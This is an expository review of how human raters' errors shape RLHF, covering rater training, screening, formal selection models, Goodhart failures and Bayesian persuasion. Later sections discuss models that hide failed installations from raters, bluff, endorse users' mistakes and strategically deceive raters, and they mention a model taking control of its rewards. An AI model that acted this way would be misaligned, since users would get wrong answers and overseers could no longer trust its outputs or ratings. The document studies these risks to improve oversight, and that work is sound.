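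The trainees learned to calculate the relevant quantity, worked through an example, practiced with feedback, and then judged 50 pairs of clips. Each group had ten people. Both trained groups followed their rule significantly more closely than untrained people did. The researchers then learned a reward function from each group's choices and checked how often it led to near-optimal driving. Training on the regret rule improved the results, but training on partial return made them worse, even though people had learned to follow the rule. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to a technical problem with recovering rewards from partial returns. They conclude that all the training interventions produced better-aligned reward functions, but they list partial-return training as an exception in their summary of results.

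In a follow-up, new participants learned a rule in the same setting and then judged clips of a spaceship in a different one. Those who had learned partial return continued to follow it. Those who had learned regret followed it no more closely than untrained people, perhaps because the calculation was tiring or because untrained people already came close to the regret rule. Yet the reward functions improved for both groups. How closely people followed the rule was therefore a poor guide to the quality of the data in both experiments, although with groups of ten, the results could easily be due to chance. The task also involved no text or false claims, so it provides no direct evidence about approval of wrong answers.

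### Correcting raters' confidence

Raters who know they can't judge an item well can skip it or pass it to a specialist. But many people misjudge their own competence, and the least competent often overestimate themselves most, a pattern called the Dunning-Kruger effect. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) tested a tutorial meant to correct this.

The 249 participants answered multiple-choice questions about logical arguments. For each question, they chose an answer, saw an AI system's advice, and could then change their choice. After six questions, they estimated how many they had got right. They then answered four more questions, during which a randomly chosen half received the tutorial. Whenever their final choice was wrong, the tutorial showed them the correct answer and explained why theirs was mistaken. Everyone then answered another six questions and again estimated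 how many they had got right. The AI advice was right on four questions in each set of six.

He et al. report that the tutorial was highly effective at improving self-assessment. Among the 87 people who had misjudged their first score and then received the tutorial, the average error in their estimates fell from 1.67 questions to 1.14.

| Estimate of own score on the first six questions | People | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
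|---|---|---|---|
| Too high | 50 | 46% | 51% |
| Too low | 37 | 73% | 55% |

The gain for people who had overestimated themselves was not statistically significant, but the loss for those who had underestimated themselves was. He et al. suggest that the tutorial made the underestimators overconfident, or that seeing the AI make mistakes made them less willing to take its advice. But participants' stated trust in the AI hardly changed, which is some evidence against the second explanation.

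Luck could produce much of the same pattern. Someone who expects to get four questions right counts as overestimating herself if she gets two right and as underestimating herself if she gets six. The overestimators therefore include many people who were unlucky, and the underestimators include many who were lucky. On new questions, both groups' scores would tend to move back toward the average, which was 57 percent across the whole study. The error in people's estimates would tend to shrink too, because the analysis left out everyone whose first estimate was exactly right.

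The random assignment avoids this problem. When He and colleagues compared everyone who had received the tutorial with everyone who had not, they found no significant difference in accuracy or in use of the AI's advice on the final six questions. They suggest that benefits for one group canceled harm to the other. A better test of that explanation would compare people who misjudged themselves and received the tutorial with similar people who did not receive it.

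He and colleagues also calculate that better self-assessment accounted for 59 percent of the accuracy gain among people who had overestimated themselves. But they define self-assessment as a person's estimated score minus her actual score. If her estimate stays at four and her score rises from two to three, her overestimation falls by one. Some of the correlation between better self-assessment and higher accuracy would therefore exist even if nobody's confidence had changed.

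Better calibration would be useful only if raters were also less confident on harder items. A rater who is right on 82 of 100 answers and claims 82 percent confidence in every verdict is perfectly calibrated, but her confidence doesn't show which 18 verdicts are wrong. Another rater might be 92 percent sure of 75 verdicts and 52 percent sure of the other 25. If she is well calibrated too, about 12 of her 18 mistakes are among those 25, and a specialist could look for those 12 by reviewing a quarter of her work. This would not catch wrong answers whose assured tone makes the rater feel sure too, so developers should check confidence separately on polished wrong answers.

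### Warning raters about a bias

The simplest response to a known bias is to tell raters about it. Personnel psychologists tried this with rater error training, which teaches raters about common mistakes such as halo and leniency so they can try to avoid them. According to *Beyond rating accuracy* (2024), an article on training assessors, H. John Bernardin and M. Ronald Buckley proposed frame-of-reference training in 1981 because rater error training had produced inconsistent results.

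One likely difficulty is that a warning describes a pattern without identifying the mistakes. Suppose a rater judges 20 right and 20 wrong answers, all of them long, and accepts 18 of the right ones and 12 of the wrong ones. After a warning about length, she becomes stricter and accepts 12 right ones and 8 wrong ones. Her false approval rate falls from 60 to 40 percent, but she now rejects 8 right answers instead of 2. Her approvals are also no more reliable, since 40 percent of the answers she accepts are still wrong.

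Raters can also miss a fault they have been told to look for. In the study by Chi and colleagues, lay raters missed many cases of endorsement that they had been asked to look for. The study had no uninstructed group for comparison, so the instructions may still have helped.

Even a small change in wording can shift ratings in unintended ways. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues changed only the question that participants answered about the vehicle, with nine or ten people per group. Asking which path had "better immediate outcomes" moved choices slightly but significantly toward partial return. Asking which path showed better decision-making had no clear effect in the original setting. For a version where tunnels sent the vehicle to random places, the researchers wrote another question to make people consider where each path ended. This question significantly increased agreement with the regret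 rule, which it was not designed to do. A developer who adds a line about length or confidence to the instructions should first test it on a few raters, using answers already checked for correctness.

Developers can also tell raters what the model is capable of. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, argue that the best rating depends partly on the model's abilities. For example, a short road along a cliff is a terrible choice for a car that sometimes swerves, but a rater who thinks the car drives perfectly may reward that choice and so train the car to attempt something it cannot do safely.

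To test whether such beliefs affect ratings, the researchers showed one group a video of a self-driving car driving well and another group a video of one drifting across lanes and crashing. A third group saw no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips of legal driving, with one clip in each pair showing faster driving and the other more cautious driving. After filtering, each group had 46 people, and the analysis used only answers given with extremely high confidence. People who had seen the crash favored cautious driving more than people who had seen the good driver (p = 0.015), though the effect was small. Neither group differed significantly from the third.

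Dandekar and colleagues also simulated raters with different beliefs about an agent that sometimes moved at random on a grid with cliffs. The agent usually performed best when the rater's beliefs were accurate. When it made no random moves, its average return was 7.92 if the rater believed this, compared with 3.47 if the rater believed that half its moves were random. But when a tenth of its moves were random, the agent did better if the rater assumed that none were.

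A similar effect is plausible with text. A rater who thinks a model is reliable on drug doses may reward an answer that states the dose, while one who knows that it often gets doses wrong may prefer an answer that refers the user to the leaflet. Showing raters a sample of the model's answers, checked for accuracy, before they start would give them a realistic idea of its reliability. Dandekar and colleagues recommend that such samples be representative, because a developer who hides the failures is manipulating raters. However, a rater who knows that a model gets one dose in five wrong can't tell from that alone which doses are wrong.

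### Screening and paying raters

Developers can also keep the raters who do good work and pay them more. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, analyze how to identify those raters when preferences have no correct answer. In their model, a rater judges a share η of the items carefully and picks at random on the rest. The company can check her work against an expert's choices, or give her some items twice and see whether she chooses the same answer. The probabilities of a match are

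$$P(\text{matches expert}) = \frac{1 + c\,\eta}{2}, \qquad P(\text{matches herself}) = \frac{1 + (1-\delta)\,\eta}{2}$$

where c measures how strongly the rater's and the expert's preferences coincide, and δ/2 is the chance that she contradicts herself even when she is careful. If c is 0.3, a rater who is careful 95 percent of the time matches the expert on 64.3 percent of items, and one who is careful 80 percent of the time matches on 62 percent. That gap is hard to detect. If δ is 0.1, the same two raters match themselves on 92.8 and 86 percent of repeated items, so the company can tell them apart with fewer checks.

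Liu and colleagues estimate that on three of four preference datasets, an expert would need to check between 100 and 500 items to tell careful raters from careless ones with reasonable reliability. For a rater who completes 1,000 comparisons a week, the expert could have to re-examine several hundred every week. Repeating items costs less because it needs no expert.

They also compare two ways of paying raters for measured quality: a bonus for anyone whose score passes a threshold, and pay that rises in proportion to the score. Under either method, the company does worse than it would if it could observe quality directly. In their model, this loss shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n under proportional pay, where n is the number of checked items, but only as 1/√(n log n) under a threshold bonus. Doubling the number of checks from several hundred would therefore cut the loss by about half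 with proportional pay and by about a third with a bonus. These are mathematical results about an idealized rater, and real raters might respond differently.

The model treats poor work as random guessing, which is the larger problem for reinforced errors. A rater who always picks the longer answer will make the same choice every time an item is repeated. With δ at 0.1, a rater who is always careful repeats her choice only 95 percent of the time, so pay proportional to consistency would reward the biased rater more. Paying for agreement with an expert has a similar weakness if the expert also prefers long answers.

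Screening for consistency can still change the data considerably. In their 2026 paper on whether RLHF data records genuine preferences, Ghafouri and colleagues examined PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. They counted a rater as inconsistent on two similar prompts if her scores differed by at least 15 points. The typical rater was inconsistent on more than a third of such pairs. One rater scored a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls 100 and an equivalent request in different words 0.

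The less consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower on average than the more consistent half. For 18.6 percent of prompts, removing highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on whether the prompt was harmful. Inconsistency in this dataset is clearly more than random error that averages out. Demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained almost none of the differences in consistency, so developers could not have used them to screen out inconsistent raters.

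But the study had no independent standard of harm, so the reversed verdicts were not necessarily more accurate. The scale may also explain part of the difference. A rater who scores every alarming prompt between 90 and 100 can never be inconsistent by 15 points, however carelessly she rates, so removing inconsistent raters would favor people who use the top of the scale. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering produces better reward models. They also point out that consistency checks miss a rater who always misreads "helpful" as "informative."

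Some inconsistency in ratings has nothing to do with errors. In another dataset, PRISM, one person scored the same friendly reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. The researchers judged that 25 of the 44 cases in which a rater gave clearly different scores to an identical exchange involved no real preference, often because the content gave people nothing to have a preference about. Excluding people for scoring a greeting inconsistently could therefore remove raters who are good at spotting errors such as wrong doses.

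For factual questions, developers can measure the false approval rate by mixing answers they have already checked into a rater's ordinary work. The mix should include right and wrong answers in both polished and plain versions. Pay should depend on both wrong answers accepted and right answers rejected, or raters could earn the most by rejecting everything. Scoring each rater reliably takes many items. If a rater accepts 12 of 40 known wrong answers, her true rate could plausibly be between 18 and 45 percent. Pooling the results of 20 raters would give a much firmer estimate of whether a training course had worked, even when there is too little data to decide which of them should get a bonus.

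## A formal account of blind selection and deliberate persuasion

A rater who catches most ordinary errors may do much worse once training or a persuader has changed which errors she sees. A few simple models with made-up numbers show how large this effect can be.

### What averaging removes

Let q be an answer's true quality and b the bias that all raters' scores share. If their random errors are independent and average zero, with variance σ², the expected squared error of the average of n scores is

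$$E\left[(\bar{s} - q)^2\right] = b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

Suppose a wrong answer deserves 4 out of 10, its polish adds one point to every rater's score, and random errors have a standard deviation of 2. One rater's score is typically off by 2.2 points, the average of four raters by 1.4, and the average of a hundred by 1.02. Adding more raters can't bring the typical error below one point, because averaging reduces only the random errors.

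Extra raters also reduce random error less if their errors are correlated. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk give the example of 1,000 raters in groups of 200 who share working conditions. If the correlation within a group is 0.1, the standard correction divides the number of raters by 1 + 199 × 0.1, or 20.9, so the 1,000 raters are equivalent to about 48 independent ones. They chose 0.1 as an illustration because nobody has directly measured this correlation among RLHF raters.

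A small shared bias can have a large effect after training. In the same paper's model, a bias that raises the preference for one answer from 50 to 53 percent raises its reward by about 0.12 relative to the other. Training then multiplies the odds of that answer over the other by exp(0.12/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. With λ at 0.1 the factor is 3.3, so two answers that were equally likely before training would appear in a ratio of 77 to 23 afterward.

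### Ten kinds of error

Suppose a model's errors come in ten equally common kinds, such as wrong doses, invented references and misleading omissions. A basic rater accepts an error of any kind with probability 0.6. A better rater, perhaps one with more expertise and a search tool, accepts errors of nine kinds with probability 0.1 but still accepts errors of the tenth kind with probability 0.6. Both raters accept correct answers with probability 0.9.

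| | Basic rater | Better rater |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted | 90% | 90% |
| Randomly drawn errors accepted | 60% | 15% |
| Errors of the missed kind accepted | 60% | 60% |

The better rater's average-case error is (9 × 0.1 + 0.6)/10 = 0.15, a quarter of the basic rater's. Her worst-case error, the rate for the kind she handles worst, is 60 percent, the same as the basic rater's. A deliberate persuader who knows which kind that is will use only that kind and get 60 percent of his wrong answers past her. If he has to guess, he will succeed 15 percent of the time on average, so knowing her weakness quadruples his success rate.

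A developer who plants 200 errors, 20 of each of ten kinds, would expect the better rater to accept about 12 of one kind and 2 of each of the others. That pattern is easy to see if whoever wrote the test thought of the tenth kind. If the test covers only the nine kinds she knows about, the false approval rate she measures will be 10 percent.

### Repeated blind selection

No persuader is needed for errors to collect in the gap. Let training run in rounds, each of which multiplies the share of every kind of answer by the rater's probability of approving it and then rescales the shares so that they add up to 100 percent. If kind k starts with share w and the rater approves it with probability a, its share after t rounds is

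$$w_k(t) = \frac{w_k(0)\,a_k^{\,t}}{\sum_j w_j(0)\,a_j^{\,t}}$$

If half of the initial answers are correct, three rounds raise that share to 97 percent with the better rater and 77 percent with the basic one. The better rater's remaining gap does little harm here because correct answers are common and she approves them more often than any other kind.

On hard problems, a model may get only one answer in a hundred right. Three rounds then raise the share of correct answers to about 25 percent with the better rater and 3 percent with the basic one. The better rater is still a much better choice, but most of the answers she approves are wrong in the way she overlooks.

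| Rounds with the better rater | Correct | Missed kind | Other nine kinds | Her false approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 10% | 89% | 15% |
| 1 | 6% | 38% | 57% | 30% |
| 2 | 15% | 68% | 17% | 50% |
| 3 | 25% | 72% | 3% | 58% |
| 6 | 53% | 47% | under 1% | 60% |
| 10 | 85% | 15% | under 1% | 60% |

After three rounds, 96 percent of the surviving errors are of the kind she tends to miss, and her false approval rate has nearly reached the persuader's 60 percent, although she is no less careful than before. Her false approval rate rises in the same way when half of the answers start out correct, but then only 3 percent of all answers are still wrong after three rounds. Blind selection can therefore concentrate errors in a rater's gap without any information about it, and it does the most damage when the model seldom produces correct answers that could compete with the wrong ones.

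Correct answers eventually outnumber errors in this example because the rater approves them more often than the missed kind of error, with probability 0.9 rather than 0.6. This happens in the sixth round with the better rater and in the twelfth with the basic one. If the missed kind were so polished that she approved it with probability 0.95, the ratio of correct answers to these errors would fall every round. Even if half of the answers were correct at the start, the missed kind would outnumber them after 43 rounds.

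The model also assumes a fixed list of answers, whereas a real system generalizes from approved answers and may write new kinds of errors. It keeps the rater fixed too. A developer who had specialists check a fresh sample of errors after each round would see the false approval rate rise from 15 to 30 to 50 percent, and could train or equip the rater to catch the tenth kind before it displaced the others. An audit before training starts would miss this rise. Finding out how far false approval rates move in practice requires measurements on real training runs.

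### When a kind of error spreads

On hard problems, the kind of wrong answer that the rater misses rose from 10 to 72 percent of answers over three rounds. With the same rater and number of rounds, it fell from 5 to 3 percent when half of the answers were correct at the start. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive a general condition that explains this difference. They apply it to answers that endorse a user's false belief, but it holds for any trait that an answer either has or lacks.

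They start from the ideal outcome of RLHF, in which the trained model writes each answer with a probability proportional to its original probability multiplied by exp(βr). Here r is the answer's reward and β is the optimization pressure, meaning how hard training pushes toward high rewards. If the reward is the logarithm of the approval probability, then exp(βr) is that probability raised to the power β, and β = 3 gives exactly the three rounds above. For a trait with an original share p, the change in its share is

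$$\Delta p = \frac{p\,(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{Z}$$

where m₁ is the average of exp(βr) among answers with the trait, m₀ is the average among answers without it, and Z is the average over all answers. A trait spreads when m₁ is larger than m₀.

For the missed kind of error, m₁ is 0.6³, or 0.216, whatever else the model writes. On hard problems, nearly all the other answers are errors that the better rater catches, so m₀ is only 0.009 and the missed kind spreads. When half of the answers are correct, m₀ is 0.384 and the missed kind shrinks. An error spreads if it does better than the model's other answers do on average, even if correct answers do better still.

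The factor p(1 − p) is close to zero when a model almost always or almost never shows the trait. Shapira and colleagues conclude that training has little sycophancy to amplify in a model that answers from its own knowledge regardless of what the user believes.

Because m₁ and m₀ are averages of an exponential, a few answers with very high rewards can outweigh all the others, and this can reverse the effect of training as the pressure β grows. Suppose half of a model's answers agree with a user's mistake and half correct it. Every correction earns a reward of 0.5. Of every 100 agreeing answers, 99 earn 0 and one is so charming that it earns 5. With β at 0.5, training lowers the share of agreeing answers from 50 to 46 percent. With β at 1 it raises the share to 60 percent, and with β at 2 to 99 percent. A developer who tested these raters only in a short, gentle training run would conclude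 that they discourage sycophancy.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) also finds that the outcome depends on extreme cases, specifically how often the measure and the goal are very far apart. It distinguishes a weak form of failure, in which pushing the measure further no longer helps the goal, from a strong form, in which it harms the goal. Failure is more likely when extreme gaps are relatively frequent, a pattern known as long tails. For rating work, this suggests examining the wrong answers with the highest scores, however rare, as well as the average error.

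### How raters' preferences enter the reward

Shapira and colleagues trace the reward for agreement, which optimization amplifies, to comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one. For each pair, they convert the probability that raters prefer the agreeing answer into log-odds, then average the results across pairs. If the reward model reproduces the raters' preferences exactly, it favors agreement on average when this average is positive and correction when it is negative. The average reward determines the direction of change under weak optimization.

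The average log-odds can favor a different answer than a simple count of wins. Suppose raters prefer the agreeing answer 60 percent of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1 percent of the time in the tenth, where the correction is unmistakably better. Agreement wins 54 percent of comparisons overall. The average log-odds are 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60, or about −0.1, so the learned reward slightly favors correction. A minority of nearly unanimous judgments can outweigh many mild preferences the other way, which is somewhat encouraging for developers who can afford experts on only a small part of the data.

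The paper also measures how often existing reward models score agreement with a user's mistake higher than a correction. The researchers took factual questions and added pressure from the user, such as a tentative suggestion of a wrong answer or a challenge to the model's first reply. For each question, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The endorsing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 percent of the questions.

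They then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of answers grew, the kept answer endorsed the user's mistake more often on questions where the reward favored agreement, and less often on the other questions. Both changes were in the direction the theory requires.

These results don't show that human raters preferred the false answer on 30 to 40 percent of questions. The theory assumes unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can learn any pattern. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that real reward models fall short of this, so some of the gaps may be reward-model error. The researchers also instructed the model to endorse or correct, so its answers may differ from what it would have written without that instruction.

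The paper conjectures that having people rate replies to questions someone else wrote should reduce sycophancy. Raters tend to prefer answers that repeat their own misconceptions, and people who rate replies to their own questions share every misconception in those questions. The paper doesn't test this idea, but it would be easy to try, and it casts doubt on ratings that users give in their own conversations.

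Developers can also correct the reward instead of changing the raters. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that stops a trait from becoming more common than it was before training. On the hard problems above, the penalty for the missed kind would have the same effect as lowering its probability of approval from 0.60 to 0.21. But the developer needs a program that detects the missed kind, and the model may then learn to exploit the program's mistakes. The correction therefore suits known problems, such as sycophancy, better than problems nobody has found.

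### Four ways for a measure to fail

Goodhart's law, named after a 1975 remark by Charles Goodhart about monetary policy, is the observation that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind it. All four can affect human ratings, but better raters help more with some than with others.

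Regressional failure comes from random error. Selecting the highest-scoring answers also favors those whose errors raised their scores. Suppose true quality and random error are independent, normally distributed and equally variable. If one rater scores an answer 3 points above average, its expected true quality is only 1.5 points above average. If four raters give it that same score on average, the expected figure is 2.4 points. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this effect as unavoidable with any inexact measure. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of problems in the theory of AI agents, calls it the easiest of the four failures to overcome, because anyone who knows how noisy the scores are can discount them. Both can be right, since discounting corrects the estimate without removing the noise.

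Extremal failure occurs when selection pushes answers into a region where the relationship between score and quality no longer holds. A wind gauge that is accurate up to its design limit may read much too low in a hurricane. Likewise, a confident tone stops being a sign of accuracy once training has made every answer confident. *Embedded Agency* describes this mechanism as harder to anticipate than the regressional one because the change can be abrupt. Adding more raters would not help, since they all learned to trust the same cue under the old conditions.

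In causal failure, the developer's intervention breaks the link between a feature of answers and their accuracy. If answers with references have tended to be more accurate, a developer might instruct the model to add references. The answers will then score higher without becoming more accurate, unless writing references also makes the model check its facts.

Adversarial failure requires another agent with its own goals. The standard example is a story, possibly untrue, that a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India led people to breed them. In the ten-kinds example, the persuader who uses only the missed kind is an adversary. Blind selection requires only selection pressure, which can produce only regressional and extremal effects by itself. The better rater's false approval rate of 15 percent was accurate for the original mix of errors but became wrong when selection changed the mix, so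 this case is closest to extremal failure.

*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, a critique of an earlier version of the scheme, objects that the adversarial category is too broad. It also raises a worry, which its author later mostly dropped, that this category depends on agents while regressional and extremal failure have statistical definitions. In rating work, a developer who looks only at the errors can't tell blind selection from deliberate persuasion. After several rounds of blind selection, nearly all the errors that reach the better rater are of the kind that rater misses, and a persuader's errors would be too. But the two processes would respond differently when the developer closes the tenth gap. A persuader can switch to an eleventh at once, while blind selection has to build up a new kind of error over several rounds.

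### Raters who see only part of the work

The raters discussed so far could read everything relevant but sometimes judged it badly. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) examines raters who reason well but don't see everything the system did. For example, someone who gives ChatGPT a thumbs-up for an answer based on web pages usually hasn't seen the pages.

The paper's main example is an AI agent that installs software while the rater sees only a log. When an installation fails, the log normally shows an error message, but the agent can add a command that suppresses it. The log then contains nothing about that program, and the rater can't tell whether the agent hid a failure or never attempted the installation.

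Suppose a successful installation is worth 10 points, a visible failure −5, no attempt 0, and a hidden failure −6, because the user won't know that anything needs fixing. Attempts succeed half the time. An agent that reports errors openly earns an average of 2.5 points, and the rater scores it correctly. An agent that hides its errors is worth an average of 2 points. But if the log shows neither a success nor an error, and the rater thinks there is a 20 percent chance of a hidden failure and an 80 percent chance of no attempt, she scores that outcome −1.2, and the agent's average score is 4.4. Training will favor hiding errors unless she considers a hidden failure at least 83 percent likely whenever she sees such a log.

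Telling raters to distrust silent logs can cause the opposite problem. In a second example, the log records only errors, so a successful installation also adds nothing to it. A rater who suspects that the agent skipped the task marks it down, so the agent learns to prove it did the work by printing long logs that the user doesn't want. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification, in which the agent reduces how much the rater underestimates its work but leaves the user worse off. They call the first problem deceptive inflation, in which a system looks better by increasing how much the rater overestimates it.

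They prove that when the truly best behavior is not among those that look best to the rater, the behavior that training selects must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, a fixed rule for what the rater sees, and raters whose choices are noisy but reasonable given what they believe. Real raters are less orderly, and the researchers expect problems in practice to be at least as bad. Hidden errors would become more common even if the agent in these examples had no intent and were a product of blind selection.

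The most direct remedy is to show raters more, for instance by recording error messages where the agent can't suppress them. Developers can also correct for what raters didn't see. In four small simulations, Lang and colleagues gave the learning algorithm an exact description of the simulated rater's beliefs. The algorithm then found the best behavior in three cases where ordinary training had failed, though the researchers attribute one of these successes to luck. In the fourth, the ratings didn't contain enough information to distinguish good behavior from bad. With real raters, a developer would have to estimate those beliefs, which can differ from person to person.

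They also discuss an unrealistic exception, in which the rater reasons perfectly and knows exactly how the agent behaves, including how often it hides errors. Her scores would then be right on average even if she saw nothing. In the example, she would know that every silent log means a hidden failure and would score it −6, so hiding failures would no longer raise the agent's score.

### A calibrated judge who convicts too often

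Knowing the persuader's strategy protects a rater less when the rater has to accept or reject an answer. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows this with a prosecutor and a judge. Both know that 30 percent of defendants are guilty. The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, and the prosecutor wants as many convictions as possible. The prosecutor decides how to investigate, such as which tests to order, and the law requires him to report the outcome honestly. The judge knows how he designed the investigation and why.

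With no investigation, the judge acquits everyone, because each defendant is probably innocent. With a perfect investigation, she convicts only the 30 percent who are guilty. The prosecutor gets more convictions with a test that comes out positive for every guilty defendant and for three sevenths of the innocent. Out of 100 defendants, 30 guilty and 30 innocent ones then test positive, so a defendant who tests positive is guilty with probability one half. At that probability, conviction and acquittal are equally good for the judge, and she convicts. She therefore convicts 60 percent of defendants, even though she knows that 70 percent are innocent.

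Her confidence is perfectly calibrated. Half of the defendants she considers 50 percent likely to be guilty are guilty, and all of those she considers certainly innocent are innocent. But she wrongly convicts 30 of the 70 innocent defendants, which corresponds to a false approval rate of 43 percent. She also reaches the right verdict in 70 cases out of 100, as many as if she had ignored the evidence and acquitted everyone.

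A model trained on accept-or-reject ratings could gain in the same way. Suppose it has 30 right answers and 70 wrong ones, and the rater accepts any answer that is at least 50 percent likely to be right. If the model makes 30 of the wrong answers look just like the 30 right ones, she accepts all 60. Calibration training cannot prevent this because her 50 percent confidence in each of those answers is already accurate.

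Raising the threshold helps. If the rater accepts only answers that are at least 80 percent likely to be right, the model can mix at most 7.5 wrong answers with its 30 right ones without her rejecting the whole group. Her false approval rate falls to about 11 percent, and she still accepts every right answer, since the model gains nothing by making those look doubtful.

Another defense is to ask raters how likely an answer is to be correct and use that probability as the reward. In the example, the prosecutor gains because a small change in the judge's belief can flip her verdict. But no investigation changes her average belief in the defendant's guilt. She has a 60 percent chance of ending up at 50 percent and a 40 percent chance of ending up at zero, which averages to the original 30 percent. If the prosecutor's payoff were her stated probability of guilt, every investigation would earn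 him the same on average. Likewise, a persuader facing a perfectly informed and calibrated rater would gain nothing by mixing wrong answers with right ones.

Real raters seldom know how a model chooses what to show them, so a persuader can also shift their average belief, which the prosecutor can't. Kamenica and Gentzkow also rule out lies about the result of the investigation, while a model can invent a source. The 43 percent is therefore not an upper limit on what a persuader could achieve. It shows that even a fully rational, calibrated rater who knows the persuader's motives can approve many wrong answers.

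### Better feedback and a model that plays along

If a model can learn to act as a persuader, better ratings might teach it to be a more careful one. In the 2022 essay *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, Ajeya Cotra makes this argument about a hypothetical company that uses human feedback to train a model powerful enough to automate scientific research. Such a model would understand its own training and its raters' psychology. Because raters make systematic mistakes, a misleading answer would sometimes earn more reward than an honest one. A model that recognized those cases and misled raters only then would earn more reward in total than one that was always honest. Cotra calls this strategy "playing the training game."

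Replacing the raters with more thoughtful people would change when deception is rewarded, and the model's incentive would shift to manipulating the new raters in the ways they overlooked. A strategic model behaves honestly whenever that brings the most reward, and deceives when deception would predictably bring more. Consistent honesty could therefore match but not beat this strategy, and only if the model never encountered a situation where deception had that predictable advantage.

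Suppose a model can answer 90 percent of questions correctly, and the better rater approves each correct answer with probability 0.9. On the remaining questions, the model can admit that it doesn't know, which she approves with probability 0.3, or bluff with the kind of error she misses, which she approves with probability 0.6. A model that is always honest averages 0.84, and a strategic one averages 0.87. If the developer closes this last gap, so that the rater approves every kind of error with probability 0.1, the strategic model also admits ignorance. Both models then average 0.84, so the ratings give no basis for choosing between them.

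Cotra makes this argument about a simplified scenario in which a company races to build the most powerful system it can, human feedback is enough to train that system, and the company takes only basic precautions. She says the assumptions about racing and precautions are a starting point for discussion, not predictions. Her main concern is that a model with this strategy would later try to take control of its rewards, and that punishing a failed attempt would make it more patient. The narrower claim about wrong answers that win approval requires fewer assumptions, but it does require a model that can predict its raters' mistakes and act on those predictions.

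The best reply is that a model doesn't start training with detailed information about its raters, so its first bluffs will be of all kinds. Suppose it bluffs as often as it admits ignorance. The basic rater accepts bluffs with probability 0.6 and admissions with probability 0.3, so three rounds of selection raise the odds of bluffing from 1:1 to 8:1. The better rater accepts random bluffs with probability 0.15 and admissions with probability 0.3, so three rounds lower the odds to 1:8. By the time the model could learn which kind of error the better rater misses, it might have largely stopped bluffing. Introducing better ratings early in training could therefore prevent a bluffing strategy from developing, whereas introducing them later would only refine it.

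This calculation treats bluffing as a single habit that strengthens or weakens as a whole. If training instead acts on each kind of bluff separately, the nine kinds she catches nearly vanish, while the kind she misses doubles relative to admissions each round. The odds of bluffing are then 0.83 after three rounds, almost as high as at the start, and 1.6 after four. Whether early feedback protects a model therefore depends on how broadly the model generalizes from a failed bluff, which can't be determined from this calculation.

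Cotra considers a related reply, that honesty may be an especially simple or natural strategy, which training would tend to find first and keep. She thinks it is risky to assume that a training method powerful enough to produce such a capable model would miss a strategy that reliably gets more reward. Her argument is strong when deception is often rewarded and the model can easily detect this, but weaker when only a few gaps in the evaluation remain and most attempts to find them fail.

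Closing each gap also makes deception harder. With the basic rater, a persuader needs no information, since any error passes 60 percent of the time. With the better rater, a persuader who tries the kinds of error in random order will test, on average, 4.5 kinds that she usually catches before reaching the one she misses. If he needs ten attempts to judge each kind, he makes 45 attempts before reaching the gap, and she rejects about 40 of them. A developer who has specialists review rejected answers would have a good chance of noticing such a series. A model that could predict the gap from its knowledge of human psychology would not need to search, so this defense weakens as models become more capable.

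An experiment could compare the two accounts. Researchers would choose a set of raters that is good except for one known gap, then train two copies of the same model. The first copy would have these raters throughout, while the second would have basic raters for the first half of training and the good raters for the second half. If early ratings prevent the strategy from forming, the first copy should exploit the gap much less often at the end of training.

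## What happened in training runs and released products

Experiments with a fixed set of answers, such as Hosking and colleagues' work on assertive tone, can't show whether training makes misleading answers more common. The ten-kinds example uses invented numbers to show how a rater's false approval rate could rise during training even if her skill doesn't change. In a study presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2025, Wen and colleagues measured this rate by having real people judge a model's answers from before and after RLHF.

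### False approvals before and after RLHF

One task used the long stories from *QuALITY*. The model read a question with two possible answers, chose one and wrote an argument for it. The other task used APPS, a collection of programming problems. A program counted as correct only if it passed all the reference tests for its problem, 34 on average.

Wen and colleagues trained two versions of the story model. One used a reward model trained on verdicts that people gave, without a time limit, on arguments about such stories. The other used a reward model trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare answers from two models. There were too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model, so the researchers studied how their raters checked programs. The raters wrote 2.4 simple tests on average, so the researchers instead rewarded any program that passed the two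 easiest reference tests. This reward correlated with individual raters' verdicts (0.59) almost as well as the raters' verdicts correlated with each other (0.63).

Wen and colleagues hired 45 people to judge answers about stories and 20 to judge programs, then dismissed those who were careless, cheated or simply agreed with the model. The 35 remaining story raters were freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. The 10 remaining program raters were engineering and computer science students who knew Python. All had completed practice rounds. Raters had 3 minutes to judge an answer with the story on screen, or 10 minutes to judge a program, which they could run on their own tests. They earned more for correct verdicts.

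| Training reward | False approval rate before | False approval rate after | All wrong verdicts before | All wrong verdicts after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Stories, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

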